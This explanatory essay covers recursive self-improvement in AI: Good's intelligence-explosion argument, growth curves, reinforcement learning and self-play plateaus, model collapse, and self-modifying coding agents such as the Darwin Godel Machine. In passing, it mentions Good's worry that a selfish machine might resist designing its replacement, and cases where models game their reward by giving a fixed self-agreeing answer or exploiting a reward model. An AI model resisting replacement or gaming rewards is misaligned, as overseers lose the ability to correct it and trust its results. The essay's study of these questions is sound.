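# Self-improving AI: whether its gains level off, and whether that leaves people useful

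## What self-improving AI is and what the question asks

Self-improving AI is artificial intelligence that helps make itself or its successors more capable. It takes two main forms. In self-learning, a system improves by training on data, games or tasks that it or its copies produced. For example, a chess program can play millions of games against itself and adjust its play according to which side won, without needing records of masters' games. In self-building, AI does some or all of the work of designing, coding and training AI systems. In an ordinary case, an engineer at an AI company asks a coding assistant why a training run is slow. The assistant rewrites a few hundred lines of code, and the faster run produces the next version of the assistant.

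Either can occur without the other, since the chess program never changes the code that trains it and the coding assistant need not learn from the code it writes. In both cases, though, an output is fed back as an input, so one improvement may help produce the next. Whether this loop speeds up, holds steady or slows down is a question about the AI. Answering it doesn't settle whether people will still have useful work alongside the resulting systems, which depends partly on the economy.

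### How a modern model is made

Most of the current debate concerns large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots and coding assistants. Each is a network with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. The weights get their first useful values in pretraining, when the network predicts each next fragment of an enormous body of text and a training algorithm adjusts the weights to make the correct fragment a little more likely. Pretraining makes the model fluent and broadly knowledgeable, but not very reliable at any particular job. Reinforcement learning comes next. The model attempts tasks, a test suite, human judge or other model scores the attempts, and the algorithm strengthens whatever led to high scores. Engineers put ordinary software around the finished model to give it instructions, tools and a memory, and to let it run step after step until a task is done. All of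 this uses compute, the computing power that trains models, runs experiments and operates the finished product.

AI can help with nearly every part of improving AI systems. Qin, Khan and Liu, in notes for a Harvard course on AI safety, mention models that optimise architectures (the layout of the network), generate training data and automate research. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, sort existing self-improving systems by whether they change the prompt, the stored memory and skills, the weights, or the code around the model. Changing the prompt takes almost no effort and leaves the model unchanged, while changing the weights alters the model itself. Changing the surrounding code can alter how the system looks for its next improvement.

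Compute is harder for AI to improve than algorithms are. A model can help design a chip, but somebody still has to build the factory and the power supply. Better algorithms need neither, so much of the debate is about algorithmic efficiency, a measure of how little training compute is needed to reach a given capability. It doubles when the compute needed halves. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

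### Good's argument and its descendants

The idea is about as old as the computer. Zhang and colleagues recount that in the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann considered machines that build other machines, and concluded that there must be a critical level of complexity. Machines below that level can build only things simpler than themselves, while machines above it can build more complex machines, and the process can become "explosive". In 1951 Alan Turing thought that machines would soon outstrip human powers once they had begun to think (cited in Muehlhauser 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*).

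I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, turned these hints into an argument. He first sketched it at length in a short essay, Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. He supposed that the hard part was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Getting from there to the level of a human baby would be mostly a matter of expense, and getting from an ordinary baby to the baby Newton would cost only a little more. People could then educate the machine, teach it its own construction and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Good foresaw that a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement, so he proposed letting it improve itself instead. He guessed that all this would happen in 1978.

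The version that everyone cites came three years later, in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Its steps are few:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that can far surpass any person in every intellectual activity.
2. The design of machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design machines better than people can, and better than itself.
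4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

He concluded, in his best-known line, that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

The last step of Good's argument is the weak one. Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that Good left it implicit that the process repeats: the first system builds a second, the second builds a third, and so on. But the premises specify neither the size of each improvement nor the time it takes. If each machine's improvement on its predecessor were half as large as the previous improvement, the chain could continue forever without coming close to an explosion. Cunningham and colleagues make the same objection in economic terms. Ideas may become harder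 to find as the easy ones run out, or the loop may depend on some input, such as experiments, that does not grow along with the machines' intelligence. Good's conclusion may be true, but it needs a premise about the rate of return that his argument does not include.

Today's vocabulary comes largely from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI and its dangers. In a mailing-list message, *Re: seed AI*, Yudkowsky (1999) claimed to have invented the term "seed AI" and defined it as an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite it. Good's machine of 1965 already surpasses everyone at everything, whereas a seed AI can begin far below people, provided that it is good enough at improving itself. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) treated as the default outcome a single seed AI that becomes superintelligent very rapidly through "recursive self-enhancement". Yudkowsky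 (2002) used the phrase that stuck, "recursive self-improvement", in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, which lists it among the advantages that artificial minds could have over evolved ones.

Neither writer had anything like a language model in mind. A seed AI reads its own source code as a programmer would, and uses that understanding to improve it. A language model's abilities lie mostly in its weights, which no programmer wrote and nobody can yet read that way. Current systems therefore improve less directly, by producing training data, tuning the software around a model, or helping with the experiments that lead to a successor.

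### What the term covers now

People have since applied the term "recursive self-improvement" to things that have little in common beyond a loop. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, surveyed the types and tried to organise them. His scheme, as Zhang and colleagues summarise it, has three levels. The lowest is self-modification without improvement, as in a computer virus that scrambles its own code to avoid detection. Weak self-improvement raises performance within a fixed method and brings diminishing returns. Strong self-improvement also improves the method of improvement. Zhang and colleagues place nearly all current language models at the weak level and hold that no deployed system has convincingly reached the strong one.

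People use the term "recursive self-improvement" inconsistently in public argument. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, finds that people agree the term refers to feedback from a model's capabilities to the improvement of models, but agree very little on how much feedback it takes. The researcher Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk apply it to any such feedback. Nathan Lambert, another researcher, reserves it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Favaro and Clark, of the AI company Anthropic, use it to mean a technology that has fully automated its own improvement. Two people can therefore agree on what AI systems do and still disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun.

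Ord uses the term as inclusively as possible. It applies whether people still do almost all the work or AI does all of it, whether systems alter themselves or build new ones, and whether the gains explode or fizzle out. This is the most useful sense because it leaves open whether progress accelerates, which only measurement can settle. The narrower term "self-sustaining acceleration" means progress that keeps speeding up while outside inputs, such as people and compute, stay constant. An intelligence explosion is very rapid growth driven by the self-improvement loop, though Cunningham and colleagues reserve that name for growth that reaches infinity in finite time in a model. Full automation is different from both, because a laboratory could hand all its research to AI and still see progress slow down if each discovery made the next one harder.

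### Four shapes of growth

A loop of this kind can produce four broad shapes of growth, which are easy to tell apart by their doubling times. For example, some measure of capability might have just doubled in a year.

Growth is accelerating if one doubling takes twelve months, the next six and the one after that three. If each doubling kept taking half as long as the one before, all of them would fit within two years, and the curve would reach infinity at the two-year mark. Acceleration can also be milder. If the doublings take twelve months, then six, four and three, with the nth taking twelve months divided by n, they keep getting faster, but their total time grows without limit, so there is no date at which the curve reaches infinity. Ord shows that a common way of modelling the loop leaves out this milder kind of acceleration.

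If every doubling takes a year, growth is exponential at a constant rate. The absolute gains become huge, but nothing in the loop is shortening the doubling time.

If the doublings take one year, then two, then four, progress adds the same quantity every year. Growth keeps slowing relative to what already exists, but progress eventually passes any level. Economists who model the loop tend to describe everything slower than exponential as "fizzling out", which is easy to misread as stopping, although the mathematics doesn't imply a halt.

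Levelling off is the remaining shape, and the only one with an upper limit. If a system gains ten points on some scale, then five, then two and a half, and each gain continues to be half the one before, it can keep improving indefinitely without ever gaining more than twenty points in total.

The shape of a curve is often unclear from its early part. Ord gives the standard example of an exponential that turns out to be the start of an S-curve because a limiting factor, negligible at first, eventually dominates. The same could happen to accelerating growth. He doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. Proponents claim that the explosive curve could fit for a while, perhaps over many orders of magnitude, before something stops it. So an intelligence explosion may well end in a plateau.

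According to a summary of his 2008 post *Recursive Self-Improvement*, Yudkowsky argued that a process capable of real progress, once turned on itself, should either flatline or "FOOM", his word for sudden runaway growth. He thought anything in between was very unlikely. In the discussion of *Sustained Strong Recursion*, from his debate that year with the economist Robin Hanson, he explained why a compiler (a program that translates other programs into machine code) flatlines when it optimises itself. It becomes faster, but what it can produce stays bounded, and running the same optimisations again finds little left to improve. Present-day AI research looks like neither extreme. Cunningham and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that its feedback is real and strengthening but still too weak to sustain an acceleration. However, people remain part of the process, so this does not yet test Yudkowsky's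 prediction about a system that works on itself alone.

### Three questions, and where a plateau could lie

The loop speeds itself up only if a more capable AI raises the rate of discovery by more than the growing difficulty of discovery lowers it. Economists can write this balance as an equation and try to measure it.

Asking whether improvement levels off also means asking where it does so and in which skills, because "capability" covers many abilities that need not improve together. Cunningham and colleagues separate narrow capabilities, such as making a training program more efficient, from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. The self-improvement loop needs only the narrow ones to continue. AI could get rapidly better at AI research while its skill at running a hospital ward hardly changed. It could also keep finding more efficient algorithms while capability itself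 stayed at a ceiling.

Another question is whether people will have useful work doing what AI leaves undone or does at too high a price. Knowing that AI's gains will level off helps answer this much less than it seems to, because the answer depends on how capable AI is when they do.

In 1962, Good expected AI to level off below people if his hopes for it failed, though he thought it "odds on" that no such ceiling existed. The machines would then be "merely fantastically useful" for retrieving information and for work that needs a little intelligence and an immense memory. They would also translate, and write music and poetry at great speed, but most of their music and poetry would seem uninspired by the standards of gifted people. Machines that fall short of gifted people may still surpass many others, so this ceiling would protect poets better than filing clerks. Good expected even these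 machines to transform research and trade.

AI could also level off above people in some skills and below them in others. An associate editor of the volume in which Good's essay appeared added a note suggesting that human scientists might keep an advantage in some very difficult fields, because they draw clues from experiences that no one can translate into machine language. The value of such an advantage depends on its role in the work. If every research project needs a person to judge what is worth trying, people who judge well become more valuable as everything else gets cheaper. An advantage at something nobody pays for earns no wages. It also matters whether a person can add the missing skill without spoiling what the machine does better alone.

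AI may also level off only after it has become better than people at everything. I. J. Good thought that human scientists might then "have to take a back seat", and he expected cheap robots designed by the machines to cause unemployment. Even then, people could still be useful. While machine time is scarce, it can make economic sense to keep the machines on the tasks where their lead is greatest and leave other tasks to people who do them worse, although nothing guarantees that this work would pay a living wage. Cunningham and colleagues add that AI that matches human researchers at the same cost would not necessarily displace them immediately, since regulation or slow adoption could keep people employed.

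Human work could also survive if AI never stopped improving. Some tasks might still need a person because the law requires a human signature or the customer wants human company.

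## How systems learn from their own output, and where that learning flattens

To learn from its own output, a model needs a supply of problems and something to score its attempts. In a board game, the rules provide both. In most of today's reinforcement learning on language models, people supply the problems and a program or another model scores the answers. Some newer systems also write their own problems. All these systems tend to improve fast at first and then slow down, and where they slow down depends a good deal on what scores the attempts.

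### Self-play in board games

AlphaGo Zero, which Google's laboratory DeepMind described in 2017, learned Go from the rules alone. Its network looks at a position and gives a probability for each legal move and an estimate of who will win. One trip round the loop goes like this:

1. The program plays against itself. Before each move it runs 1,600 simulations of how play might continue, using the network to decide which continuations deserve attention. This search usually finds better moves than the network's first guess.
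2. The rules determine who won.
3. Training adjusts the weights so that the network's move probabilities come closer to the search's choices, and its estimates closer to the actual results.
4. The improved network directs the next search, which starts from better guesses.

Silver and colleagues reported in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017) that AlphaGo Zero overtook the version of AlphaGo that beat the champion Lee Sedol after 36 hours of training. After three days it beat that version by 100 games to 0. Most of the rise in its rating came on the first day, and then the gains slowed. A network about twice as deep, trained for 40 days, reached a higher rating. Its successor, AlphaZero, applied nearly the same training loop to chess and the Japanese game shogi. In chess it passed Stockfish, a leading conventional program, after about 300,000 training steps, and the remaining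 400,000 steps added comparatively little.

The network learns from the difference between what it would have played and what the search found. This difference shrinks as the network learns, and once the two agree, there is little left to learn, even if both are wrong. A larger network or a longer search can make them differ again. People have since beaten very strong Go programs with odd strategies, so even strong programs do not play perfectly.

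### Reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's book on this stage of training, distinguishes two sources of reward for language models. One is a program that compares a mathematical answer with the known one or runs code against its tests. The other is a reward model, a second network that has learned from human preferences to score answers. The program gives the same answer the same score every time and takes almost no compute. The reward model only approximates human preferences, and the model in training can find answers that it scores too highly.

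With a checking program, the loop begins with a problem and its known answer. The model writes a group of attempts, perhaps sixteen, and the checker gives each a 1 or a 0. A widely used algorithm called GRPO then works out an "advantage" for each attempt:

advantage = (reward of the attempt − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. If four of the sixteen succeed, the average is 0.25, and each success has an advantage of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If all sixteen fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue that this is why ordinary reinforcement learning has difficulty with the hardest problems.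 The advantages are also zero when all sixteen succeed. So the model learns only from problems it solves some of the time, and as it improves, it comes to solve many of those every time.

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, measured the slowdown. They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour), mostly on a model with 8 billion weights that practised mathematics. They kept 1,000 problems out of training and, every 100 steps, had the model try each of them 16 times. To the average share of correct answers, the pass rate, they fitted an S-shaped curve:

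R = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B)

- R is the pass rate once the run has used an amount C of compute.
- R₀ is the pass rate from which the curve starts.
- A is the asymptote, the pass rate that the curve approaches however much compute the run uses.
- C_mid is the compute at which the run has made half of its eventual gain.
- B sets how steeply the curve climbs.

With the standard settings, the fitted curve reaches half of the model's eventual gain at about 2,500 GPU-hours (C_mid), 79 percent at 5,000, 93 percent at 10,000 and 98 percent at 20,000. The curve's asymptote is 0.61, so 39 percent of attempts would still fail even with unlimited compute.

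A curve like this is useful if it predicts the rest of a run. Khatri and colleagues fitted it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their largest run, which gave an asymptote of 0.645, and let the run continue to 100,000. The pass rate flattened near 0.65. A power law, which researchers usually fit to pretraining, implied from the same data that the model would eventually solve everything. When they started the fit later in the run, the power law's asymptote dropped from 1.0 to 0.74, while the S-curve's stayed the same.

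This is good evidence for the S-shape, though predicting the results of doubling the compute was an easier test than it sounds. The fitted parameters imply that the run had already made about 93 percent of its eventual gain by the end of the data used for fitting. Only the last few percent remained to be predicted, though the power law's prediction for that part was badly wrong.

The asymptote also moves when people change the setup:

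| Setup | C_mid (GPU-hours) | B | A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard run, 8 billion weights | 2,542 | 1.92 | 0.610 |
| Room for longer answers | 11,272 | 1.89 | 0.645 |
| Larger batches (2,048 instead of 768) | 10,909 | 1.70 | 0.645 |
| Larger model (Llama-4 Scout) | 4,242 | 1.65 | 0.710 |

Repeated runs gave a margin of error of about 0.02 on A, so these differences are real. Longer answers and larger batches slowed learning but raised the level it eventually reached. In an earlier version of the recipe, more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised A from 0.52 to 0.61. The fitted asymptote is therefore a forecast for one model practising one set of problems by one method, and is only weak evidence of how good language models can get at mathematics.

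Some runs haven't flattened yet. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted two runs with both the S-curve and a line that rises by the same amount with every doubling of compute. Over the fitted range, the two fits were often nearly indistinguishable. When they continued training to almost twice the compute, the run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the line, which has no ceiling, while the run on mathematics and code flattened as the S-curve predicted. An S-curve looks straight through its middle, so the mathematics run may not have reached the point where it flattens.

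### New ability, or the old ability made reliable

A rising pass rate could mean that the model has learned to solve new problems, or that it now reliably solves problems it used to solve occasionally. If training only improves reliability, the loop can't take a model beyond the abilities it gained in pretraining.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to separate how reliably a model solves problems from which problems it can solve at all. They used pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. Pass@1 reflects the first, and pass@k for a large k comes closer to the second. On a single attempt, models trained with reinforcement learning beat the base models they started from. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models overtook them. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark,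 a base model with 32 billion weights was ahead by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent while pass@256 fell.

With that many attempts, a model might reach a right answer through bad reasoning, so Yue and colleagues checked the reasoning in the solutions. Base models had solved 25 of the hardest problems in one set, and for 24 of them at least one attempt contained correct reasoning. They found the same pattern in programming, where passing every test by luck is nearly impossible. Distillation, in which a smaller model trains on a stronger model's worked solutions, did extend what the smaller model could solve. They concluded that the reinforcement learning of the time drew on reasoning the base model already had.

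The best-known evidence on the other side is ProRL ("prolonged reinforcement learning"). According to Khatri and colleagues, it trained a small model for about 2,000 steps on a mixture of reasoning tasks and uncovered solution strategies beyond the base model's. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) states the claim in a more testable form, that the trained model could solve some problems that extensive sampling from the base model had not solved. Yue and colleagues had left open whether much longer training would change their result.

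Longer training eventually stalls as well. *BroRL* (2025) started from a ProRL model that had plateaued after 3,000 steps. Further training with 16 attempts per problem stagnated and then made the model worse, but 512 attempts per problem got it improving again. This may be because a larger group of attempts is more likely to include a rare success, and without a success there is nothing to reinforce. If a model solves a problem once in 200 tries, a group of 16 attempts contains a success about 8 percent of the time, and a group of 512 about 92 percent.

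Cheng and colleagues found both patterns in one study. In mathematics, training mostly raised pass@1 and lowered pass@1024. On a planning task called BoxNet, where the base model rarely succeeded, training raised pass@1 from 3.8 to 9.9 percent and pass@1024 from 34 to 51 percent. When they sorted solutions by strategy, they found that the trained model used fewer strategies per question, but 12.7 percent of its answers used one that had not appeared in the base model's 16 attempts. Those strategies may not be new, since 16 attempts can easily miss a rare one. They also show mathematically that shifting weight among existing strategies is enough to widen or narrow the range of problems a model solves.

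An experiment in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that training can change a model only slightly. The researchers had a base model write solutions to competition problems. Wherever its first choice of next token (a word or piece of one) differed from the trained model's, they used the trained model's choice instead. They replaced about 4 percent of tokens, which recovered 90.5 percent of the gain from training. Making the base model open with the word "Alright", as the trained model did, recovered 35 percent alone. The base model could evidently do most of the reasoning when steered at a few points. But the steering came from the trained model, and simple rules for inserting words like "Wait" did not reproduce it.

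Training may add something new when it teaches a model to combine old skills. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied a puzzle in which the model must use arithmetic on given numbers to reach a target. Training carried over to larger puzzles and to solution shapes that the model had not practised, though its performance on some shapes stayed fragile. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that practising skills separately was not enough to teach a model to combine them. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on problems made by chaining two others together. A model with 4 billion weights then improved from 40 to 69 percent accuracy on chains of three problems.

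On balance, the evidence supports Yue and colleagues' claim about typical runs but contradicts it as a general law. Most of the gain is in reliability rather than new ability, but that distinction matters less in practice than it sounds, because a solution that appears once in a thousand attempts is of little use to anyone who can't recognise it. For problems that a model never solves, outside help works better than reinforcement learning alone. Cai and colleagues gave models a teacher's worked solutions to about 20 problems near the edge of their ability, resumed reinforcement learning, and did this for three rounds. Pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, rose by 9.8 percentage points over the base models, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning left it half a point lower.

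### Systems that set their own problems

In all of these experiments, people write the problems, and a model eventually runs out of them. In Absolute Zero and R-Zero, both from 2025, the model writes its own problems. One role proposes them, the other solves them, and training updates both.

Absolute Zero, R-Zero and Agent0 differ in how they check answers. According to *Learning What to Practice* (2026), Absolute Zero poses tasks about small programs and runs the code to check whether a solution is right and whether the task is usefully difficult. R-Zero poses mathematical questions, rewards the proposer when the solver is uncertain, and penalizes repetition. Agent0, a successor, lets the solver use tools and treats its most common answer as correct.

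Training a model on the majority vote among its own answers can help if the model is usually right. Suppose a question has only two plausible answers and the model picks the right one 60 percent of the time. The majority of 11 attempts will be right about 75 percent of the time, so it is better to train on than a single attempt. If the model is right only 40 percent of the time, the majority is right about 25 percent of the time, and training on it reinforces the error. Voting therefore strengthens whichever answer the model already favors. *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (2026) describes an extreme case in which models rewarded for agreeing with themselves learned to ignore the question and give a fixed answer, which earns perfect agreement.

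The gains tend to come in the first few rounds. *Tool-R0* (2026) trained models over five rounds to use software tools on tasks the models had invented. Accuracy rose rapidly after the first round. The smaller models typically peaked around the third round and then levelled off or slipped, while a model with 3 billion weights was still improving at the end. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) found the same flattening after the third of six rounds in a related method, but its model was learning to match a fixed set of examples, which itself limits improvement. Five or six rounds are too few to show whether a plateau is permanent, and the larger model's results in *Tool-R0* suggest that greater capacity can at least delay it.

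In several loops, the model has got worse. *Survive or Collapse* (2026) had a model write short Python functions and predict what they would print. A filter decided which of these tasks entered training. When the researchers removed it, the model collapsed and did not recover, whichever reward they used. They got the same result in a tiny artificial language, which rules out a quirk of Python as the cause. *R-Diverse* (2026) identifies a less obvious failure, in which new problems look different but exercise the same skills, or return to the themes of earlier rounds. The model then runs out of new practice even though the number of problems keeps growing.

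*When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) argues that this learning flattens because a loop that generates both the questions and the answers cannot add information on its own. AlphaGo Zero is consistent with this, because the rules of Go already determine perfect play and self-play uses computation to work some of it out. In Absolute Zero, a Python interpreter plays a role similar to the rules of Go. A model voting on its own answers to mathematics problems has no equivalent, which may be why some later systems bring in outside material. SPICE, for example, draws its questions and reference answers from documents.

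### What happens without a filter

In a simpler loop, which uses no score, each model trains on text written by the previous one. Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *AI Models Collapse When Trained on Recursively Generated Data*, found that models trained this way degrade over successive generations. They first lose the rare parts of the original data and eventually produce text that barely resembles it.

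Sampling alone can cause this. Suppose one document in a thousand mentions a certain rare disease. If a model learns that proportion exactly and writes a thousand documents, there is about a 37 percent chance that none of them mentions the disease. A successor trained only on those documents would then learn nothing about the disease, and neither would any later model in the chain. Each generation can lose other uncommon material in the same way, and adds errors of its own.

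The result depends heavily on throwing the real data away. In the same experiments, keeping a tenth of the original text greatly reduced the damage. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser and colleagues, 2024) compares two approaches, replacing the old data in each generation and adding new data to it. In a simple statistical model, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations when data is replaced, but never exceeds about 1.64 times the first generation's error when data accumulates. But *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob and colleagues) shows that even a small fixed share of synthetic data can stop larger training sets from helping.

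The other remedy is to filter the model's output. If a program discards every wrong proof before the next model trains, the remaining proofs are better than the current model's average output, so the next model can learn from them. But the training data can still lose variety. A filter that keeps every right answer may let through a thousand copies of the same easy one, and rare approaches then disappear, much as the rare disease did.

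### Checking an answer and producing one

All of these loops depend on checking an answer being easier or more reliable than producing one. For example, it is hard to find the factors of a large number but easy to multiply them to see if they are right. With such a check, a model can generate many attempts, keep the better ones and train on those. If the check is no better than the model's own first guess, selection adds nothing, and further rounds reinforce mistakes as well as correct answers.

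In *Mind the Gap*, Song and colleagues (2025) measured this gap by having models score their own answers, then measuring how much the answers improved when filtered by those scores. Models gained little on factual questions, since checking who won a prize takes the same knowledge as naming the winner. Where a gap existed, repeated self-improvement closed it within a few rounds, because the model learned to produce answers it would score highly but didn't get correspondingly better at scoring.

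An outside check, such as a proof checker, doesn't wear out in this way, though problems at the right level can still run short. Much of what people want from a model has no such check. *What Broke & Why* acknowledges that no program can score most open-ended helpfulness, and *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) notes that when a language model does the judging, the judge's competence limits the reward. Building AI includes both tasks that can be checked this way and tasks that can't. Researchers can time a training run before and after changing its code, but they may need months to find out whether a line of research was worth starting.

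## How systems rewrite the software that builds them

In the self-learning loops above, people wrote the training code and the loop changed only the weights. Changes are harder to check when a system rewrites its own code, because a bad change can damage its ability to make or judge the next one. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber designed the strictest solution, a program that changes itself only after proving that the change will help.

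### Proof before every change

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program with two parts. One acts in the world, for instance by steering a robot, and the other searches for proofs. The program begins with axioms that describe its hardware, its own code, whatever its designers know about the environment, and its utility function, which is typically the expected reward over the rest of its life. The proof searcher tests candidate programs, each paired with a candidate proof that switching to it now gives higher expected utility than keeping the old code. When a proof is valid, the machine runs the new program, which may overwrite anything, including the proof searcher.

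Keeping the old code includes continuing to search for a better rewrite. A valid proof that switching beats keeping the old code therefore also shows that waiting for a better rewrite isn't worthwhile. This is why Schmidhuber could argue that every switch is the best available, given the axioms and the original searcher.

Some rewrites can be proved useful with a short proof. For example, doubling the speed of a subroutine in the proof searcher clearly saves more time than it takes to install. But Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that any consistent set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unprovable. As Schmidhuber acknowledged, even a machine with unlimited computing power must ignore improvements that it cannot prove. A real machine must also ignore those whose proofs take too much time or memory.

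For a language model, the trouble starts much earlier, because nobody has axioms from which to prove that a change will help. Whether a new tool for running tests would improve a coding assistant, for example, depends on how a network with billions of weights responds to the tool and on what jobs people bring. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) points out that a testing tool tuned to one set-up may confuse the agent in another. Zhang, Hu and colleagues therefore tried out each change instead of trying to prove that it would help.

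### One cycle of the Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine consists of coding agents, each a language model plus a Python program that supplies its instructions and tools. These agents repair software, and since their own Python programs are software too, they can work on themselves. The first agent had just two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing or overwriting whole files. A cycle goes as follows:

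1. The system picks a parent from an archive of all the working agents so far.
2. The parent goes through the logs of its own benchmark attempts and proposes one new feature.
3. The parent writes that feature into a copy of its own code, which becomes a new agent, the child.
4. The child attempts ten benchmark tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts fifty more, and on one of the two benchmarks the best agents go on to a total of 200.
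5. The child enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

The chance of an agent becoming a parent is proportional to a weight:

weight = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−10 × (score − 0.5))) × 1 ÷ (1 + children)

An agent's score is the share of tasks it solves, and "children" counts the working agents already made from it. An agent that solves half its tasks and has no children has a weight of 0.5, which falls to 0.1 once it has four. A childless agent that solves 20 percent still has a weight of about 0.05, so the system sometimes returns to a weak one. This proved useful because the best agent's ancestors included two that had scored below their parents.

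After 80 cycles, the best agent solved 50 percent of the tasks on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, up from 20 percent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14 to 38 percent on the 50 tasks used to guide the search, but only from 14.2 to 30.7 percent on the full benchmark. Some of that shortfall is to be expected when a search picks the agent that scores highest on a small sample.

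Zhang and colleagues also ran versions with a part missing:

| Version | SWE-bench (%) | Polyglot sample (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0 | 14.0 |
| Full system | 50.0 | 38.0 |
| The starting agent makes every change | 39.0 | 28.0 |
| No archive, always modifies the latest agent | 23.0 | 14.0 |
| Always modifies the best scorer | 39.7 | 30.0 |

SWE-bench scores rose by 19 points even when the starting agent made every change and improved agents took no part in improving others. The full system gained 30 points, so self-improvement in the strict sense accounts for about 11 of them. That effect does seem to be real, since 51 percent of the agents produced by the full system could still edit code, compared with 33 percent when the starting agent made every change.

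A run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and, according to The Decoder, cost about $22,000. The run did not change the language model's weights, the benchmarks, the rule for picking parents or the upkeep of the archive. Later systems let some of these parts change. *FreeEvolve* (2026) lets the agent run its own improvement campaign and learn from the results how to run the next one, and it matched or beat hand-designed procedures in four environments. The *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) kept the Polyglot test but changed how agents modify themselves. It raised a stronger starting agent's score from 50.8 to 93.2 percent on 60 tasks, which leaves little room for further gains on that sample.

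### Better tools or a better model

These systems improve the software around a model. The best agent on SWE-bench had gained an editor that could view a few lines at a time and replace a single passage, and a routine that made several attempts and used a model to choose among them. Changes like these make better use of abilities the model already has, and Zhang and colleagues accept that the underlying model limits what their system can achieve.

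Such gains don't always carry over to a different model. When the researchers switched the SWE-bench winner from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 59.5 percent of the tasks, compared with 19 percent for the starting agent using the same new model. But the Polyglot winner, which had developed around OpenAI's o3-mini, beat its starting agent by little more than one percentage point with either Claude model. Its new software had probably made up for weaknesses in o3-mini that the Claude models didn't share.

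Improving the model itself means changing the code or data used to train it, and everything built on the model then improves too. But testing a change takes much more computing power, because it may require a whole training run.

AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that Google runs on its Gemini models, avoids most of that expense by making computation more efficient rather than changing what a model learns. It proposes edits to a program, and an automatic test scores them. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) cites two of Google's reported results. In Gemini's training, AlphaEvolve sped up a key kernel (a low-level routine that runs on the chips) by 23 percent. It also found a better rule for scheduling jobs, which recovered 0.7 percent of Google's worldwide compute.

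Gemini thus helped make its own training cheaper, which is a form of self-improvement, though a weak one. If the kernel took up a tenth of a training run, speeding it up by 23 percent would shorten the run by less than 2 percent. The scheduling gain saves a lot of money, but a company can reclaim the same idle machines only once.

### Agents that run the training

In *A-Evolve-Training*, Shi, He and colleagues (2026) at Amazon describe a system of agents that ran the later training of a Nemotron model with 30 billion weights for Nvidia's open competition in logical puzzles. Each round launched eight identical coding agents. One reran the standard recipe to measure how much scores varied by chance, and the other seven each explored a different kind of change, such as the mixture of data or the training schedule. Another agent then read the results and wrote the search plan for the next round.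 People prepared the workspace and did not intervene again until the final submission.

| Round | Internal test score | Public leaderboard score |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

The best human entry scored 0.87, and the system ranked eighth among roughly 4,000 entries at the start of June 2026. By round three, the agents had found ways to raise the internal score, mainly on equation puzzles, where it went from about 0.65 to as high as 0.82, but the leaderboard score barely moved. The next plan was therefore to try changes that might lower the internal score but raise the leaderboard score.

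Shi and colleagues are somewhat generous in regarding this reversal as discovery. They reason that the system had changed what it counted as evidence, but the planning agent was already under fixed instructions to treat the leaderboard as authoritative and to watch the gap between the two scores. Noticing that the gap had opened was still useful, and human researchers spend much of their time on this kind of work. The leaderboard both guided the search and supplied the final score, which may have inflated the result a little, as it may for human competitors. The campaign ran only once, on one model.

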